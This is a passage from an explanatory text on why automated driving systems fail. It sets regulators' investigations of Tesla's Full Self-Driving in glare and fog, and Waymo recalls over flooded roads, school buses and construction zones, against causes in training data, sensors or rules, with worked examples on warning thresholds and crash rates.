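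The studies that changed the mix of data had clearer results. Fine-tuning on selected AAL speech narrowed the gap in speech recognition, keeping captions in all languages improved accuracy outside the West, and retraining one layer on household photographs from around the world cut the regional gap by about two-thirds. *DiaLLM* had mixed results, which shows that adding such data doesn't always work, particularly when it is a small addition to a finished model. Adding more data of other kinds is no substitute. Omnilingual can transcribe more than 1,600 languages, but its word error rate is about 9 percentage points higher for Irish speakers of English than for speakers from southern England.

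## Investigations and recalls of automated cars

Outside testers can count a released product's mistakes, but safety regulators can also make its maker explain them. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports from companies that make automated driving systems, investigates possible defects, and publishes companies' recall reports. These records describe a few failures in detail, and they exist only because something went wrong.

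### Data, sensor or rule

Suppose that three cars fail to brake for a pedestrian at the same foggy crossing, each for a different reason.

| Cause | What happened | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The image shows the pedestrian, but the detector trained on few images like it and misses the person | More foggy images, or more weight on them in training |
| Sensor | Fog hides the pedestrian from the camera | Another kind of sensor, or a lower speed |
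| Rule | The detector reports a pedestrian, but other code lets the car drive on | A change to that code |

Investigators could often tell these causes apart by comparing the camera image, the detector's output and the car's decision. To show that scarce training data caused a failure, they would also need the developers' counts of foggy training images and, ideally, a data-mixture experiment like those described earlier.

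### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that drives a Tesla while a person supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust that led the agency to open an investigation on 17 October 2024. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

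On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis, a further stage. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the number of vehicles under investigation had risen to about 3.2 million, partly because newer models were now included. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed the system did not detect "common roadway conditions" that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency found further crashes in Tesla's answers to its questions, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. It also planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

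Tesla began developing an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know which cars had the update, and it was concerned that the updated software could fail too. In a companion summary with the same title, NHTSA notes that Tesla told investors in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the problem of glare.

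In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common during vehicle operation". This group of conditions is narrower than the invented detector's "low visibility" because it leaves out ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights may be able to handle. The agency also asked whether several public statements were accurate, including a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Drivers who believe such statements may use the system more often in poor visibility, which would raise the group's deployment share.

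Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those for details of each crash and for material related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The deadline for the questions about training data did not change.

The public may never see much of this material. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that Tesla's response had no public version because Tesla had requested confidentiality for all of it. In *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla made a similar request for data on 22 incidents, arguing that publication would help its competitors. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash in October, refers to the visibility investigation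 in the present tense. The July letter calls the defect "alleged", and an investigation does not establish that a defect exists.

### Possible causes of the Tesla crashes

The published filings show that investigators consider scarce training data worth checking as a possible cause of the nine crashes, but do not establish that it caused any of them. For two versions of the visibility software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, NHTSA asked for the size of the training, validation and test sets, and for the number of examples in each that represent fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asked how often the software was right and wrong, with missed conditions and false alarms counted separately. These questions make sense only if at least part of the software is a trained classifier.

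In these conditions, FSD has to detect what is on the road and recognise when it can't. A camera facing a low sun may record nothing of the car in front, but the washed-out image is evidence that the camera is blinded, and a classifier could learn to recognise such images from enough examples. A crash could therefore begin with a limit of the sensor and also involve a shortage of training data for the software that should have warned the driver.

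Fog makes the second task harder. When it hides a vehicle completely, the image can look much like one of an empty road, although the low contrast and missing horizon are clues to the fog.

The warning also has to come early. At 60 miles an hour a car travels about 27 metres a second, so a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 40 metres before braking, and hard braking takes roughly another 50. If fog hides a stationary car until it is 50 metres away, even a perfect detector would alert the driver too late, so the software would have to respond to the fog itself.

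Developers also choose how certain the software must be before it gives a warning. Suppose that the cameras are blinded in 200 of 10,000 moments of driving. The same trained classifier could give these results at two settings:

| Setting | Blinded moments caught | Blinded moments missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 180 | 20 | 98 |
| Strict | 120 | 80 | 10 |

The strict setting misses four times as many blinded moments, even though the model and its training data are the same. A company that receives complaints about needless braking has a reason to prefer the strict setting. NHTSA asked Tesla what it had done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary slowing in poor visibility, and whether those changes had led to more missed conditions.

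Drivers may miss even a correct warning. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and the agency asked why. If a driver overlooked a yellow message, the fault would lie in the alert's design, and adding foggy images to the training set would not fix it.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi (a driverless taxi) came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The flood swept the car away, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. The recall, filed in May, covers 3,791 vehicles.

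This looks partly like a logical edge case, a special combination of a program's rules. The car had detected the water, but on faster roads it could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. A tester who knew nothing about the car's training data could have put "flooded lane" and "higher-speed road" in a decision table and asked what the car should do.

It isn't purely a matter of rules, because the car had only found that the water might be untraversable. Seen from above, a shallow puddle and a deep flood can look alike, so the car has to act on an uncertain estimate. If *p* is the probability that the water is too deep, stopping is the better choice when

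*p* × (cost of driving into deep water) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of stopping needlessly).

If driving into deep water is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever *p* is above about 1%. On a fast road, where a needless stop could cause a crash, the ratio might be only 10, which would raise the threshold to about 9%. Better training data could improve the estimate of *p*, but people have to decide how bad each mistake is. Waymo doesn't state in the report whether hand-written or learned code made the choice.

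FOX 7 Austin reports that another Waymo car made the opposite mistake in early May. It blocked traffic in Austin, apparently because of water on the road, while people in the next lane drove through without difficulty.

As a first remedy, on the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict service at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This reduced the deployment share of one group, flooded roads, without changing the error rate on it. Such restrictions work only if the company can predict where the water will be. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, describes the permanent remedy as still under development. That month Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo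 robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### Stopped school buses

The recall of December 2025 is even more clearly connected to rules. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, but some then drove on before the bus had finished. Waymo explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

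The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. A car waiting for a school bus could then determine that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. The feature had not caused this problem before the release.

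Each instruction makes sense alone, but the failure appeared when they conflicted. This is a corner case in the older sense, and it is easy to write a rule that a car should stay where it is for an active school bus even if it seems to be in the way. The prediction method may well be a learned model, and if so, changing it exposed a gap in the rules around it. Nothing in Waymo's description suggests that school buses were scarce in its training data.

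Waymo identified the problem in October and updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. It linked 12 traffic citations to the problem but no collisions.

The violations continued, which suggests that this rule was not the whole problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus in clear daylight and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. This account comes from the preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that investigates accidents.

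A person gave the wrong answer, but the question suggests that the software could not confidently identify what was in view. Scarce data could contribute to such uncertainty. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Waymo had collected data on the district's school buses in December, apparently to recognise them better. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quoted a statement in which Waymo mentioned collecting "various light patterns and conditions" and said that its performance had improved materially since the software update. But a company may collect more examples as a precaution, so this doesn't show that Waymo had too few before.

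In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The new rule may have fixed the conflict it addressed but left other causes in place. Waymo can't check every school bus, set of lights and viewing angle, as a programmer who fixes a 29 February bug in a booking function can check every date.

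### Construction zones

In July 2026, Waymo filed a recall of 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones at speed. It gave two possible causes, saying that the cars put too much priority on avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six events in Phoenix in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs they did not recognise. In seven more events near San Francisco, cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

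The first group looks like a failure of perception, while the second could be a failure of perception, priorities or both. Waymo's remedy improved recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority, and made a car slow down when it detects that it may be in one. The last change helps even if recognition stays imperfect, because the car slows down without first having to confirm that it is in a construction zone.

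Similar incidents followed in November, and California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. CBS News reports that Waymo had already taken corrective action for the earlier incidents. Waymo then filed another recall over closed freeway lanes while it was still working on a remedy. The repeated failures suggest that adjusting the priorities was not enough, but they don't show whether the remaining problem was too few examples, poor use of the examples Waymo had, or another part of the software.

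### Crashes without a denominator

Investigators chose the nine Tesla crashes because they happened in poor visibility, so the crashes can't show how much more dangerous FSD is in fog than in clear conditions. Estimating that difference requires knowing how far the cars drove in each.

Suppose a fleet drives a billion miles and has 9 crashes in poor visibility and 81 in clear conditions. If 10% of the miles were in poor visibility, the crash rate is 0.09 per million miles in both conditions. If only 1% were, the rate in poor visibility is 0.9 per million miles, which is 11 times the rate of about 0.08 in clear conditions. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by vehicle model and by driving mode, such as FSD or manual driving, but not by weather. Investigators would also need figures for human drivers in the same conditions, since people also crash in fog.

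The number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla told investigators that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period. If Tesla's records contained only half of the low-visibility crashes, the true rate would be twice the recorded one. These labels are on crash records rather than training images, but a company that can't reliably search its records for crashes in fog would also have trouble measuring how often its system fails in fog.

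Crash reports can also arrive late. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 on 27 June 2024, seven months later. NHTSA began a separate audit after finding numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

A controlled test would supply the missing counts. Suppose that the developers of the invented pedestrian detector move a dummy across a test track 500 times in light fog and 500 times in dense fog. They record every success and every miss, then repeat the runs with a detector trained on more foggy images, and again with the original detector and an added thermal camera. The results might look like this:

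| Fog | Missed by original detector | Missed after training on more fog | Missed with thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Dense | 80% | 78% | 15% |

In light fog, extra training data removes most of the misses, so scarcity was a large part of the problem. In dense fog, extra data makes almost no difference, but adding another sensor helps a lot. With 500 runs in each cell, these percentages have a 95% margin of error of about four points at most, so a fall from 80% to 78% could easily be luck. To look for a faulty rule, the developers would count the runs in which the detector found the dummy but the car kept going.

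Such a test also has weaknesses. Fog from a machine may look different from fog on a road, and a dummy doesn't hesitate at the kerb as a pedestrian might. An outside laboratory could produce the first column by testing a car that anyone can buy. The second column requires the training data and the means to retrain the detector, which usually only the manufacturer has.
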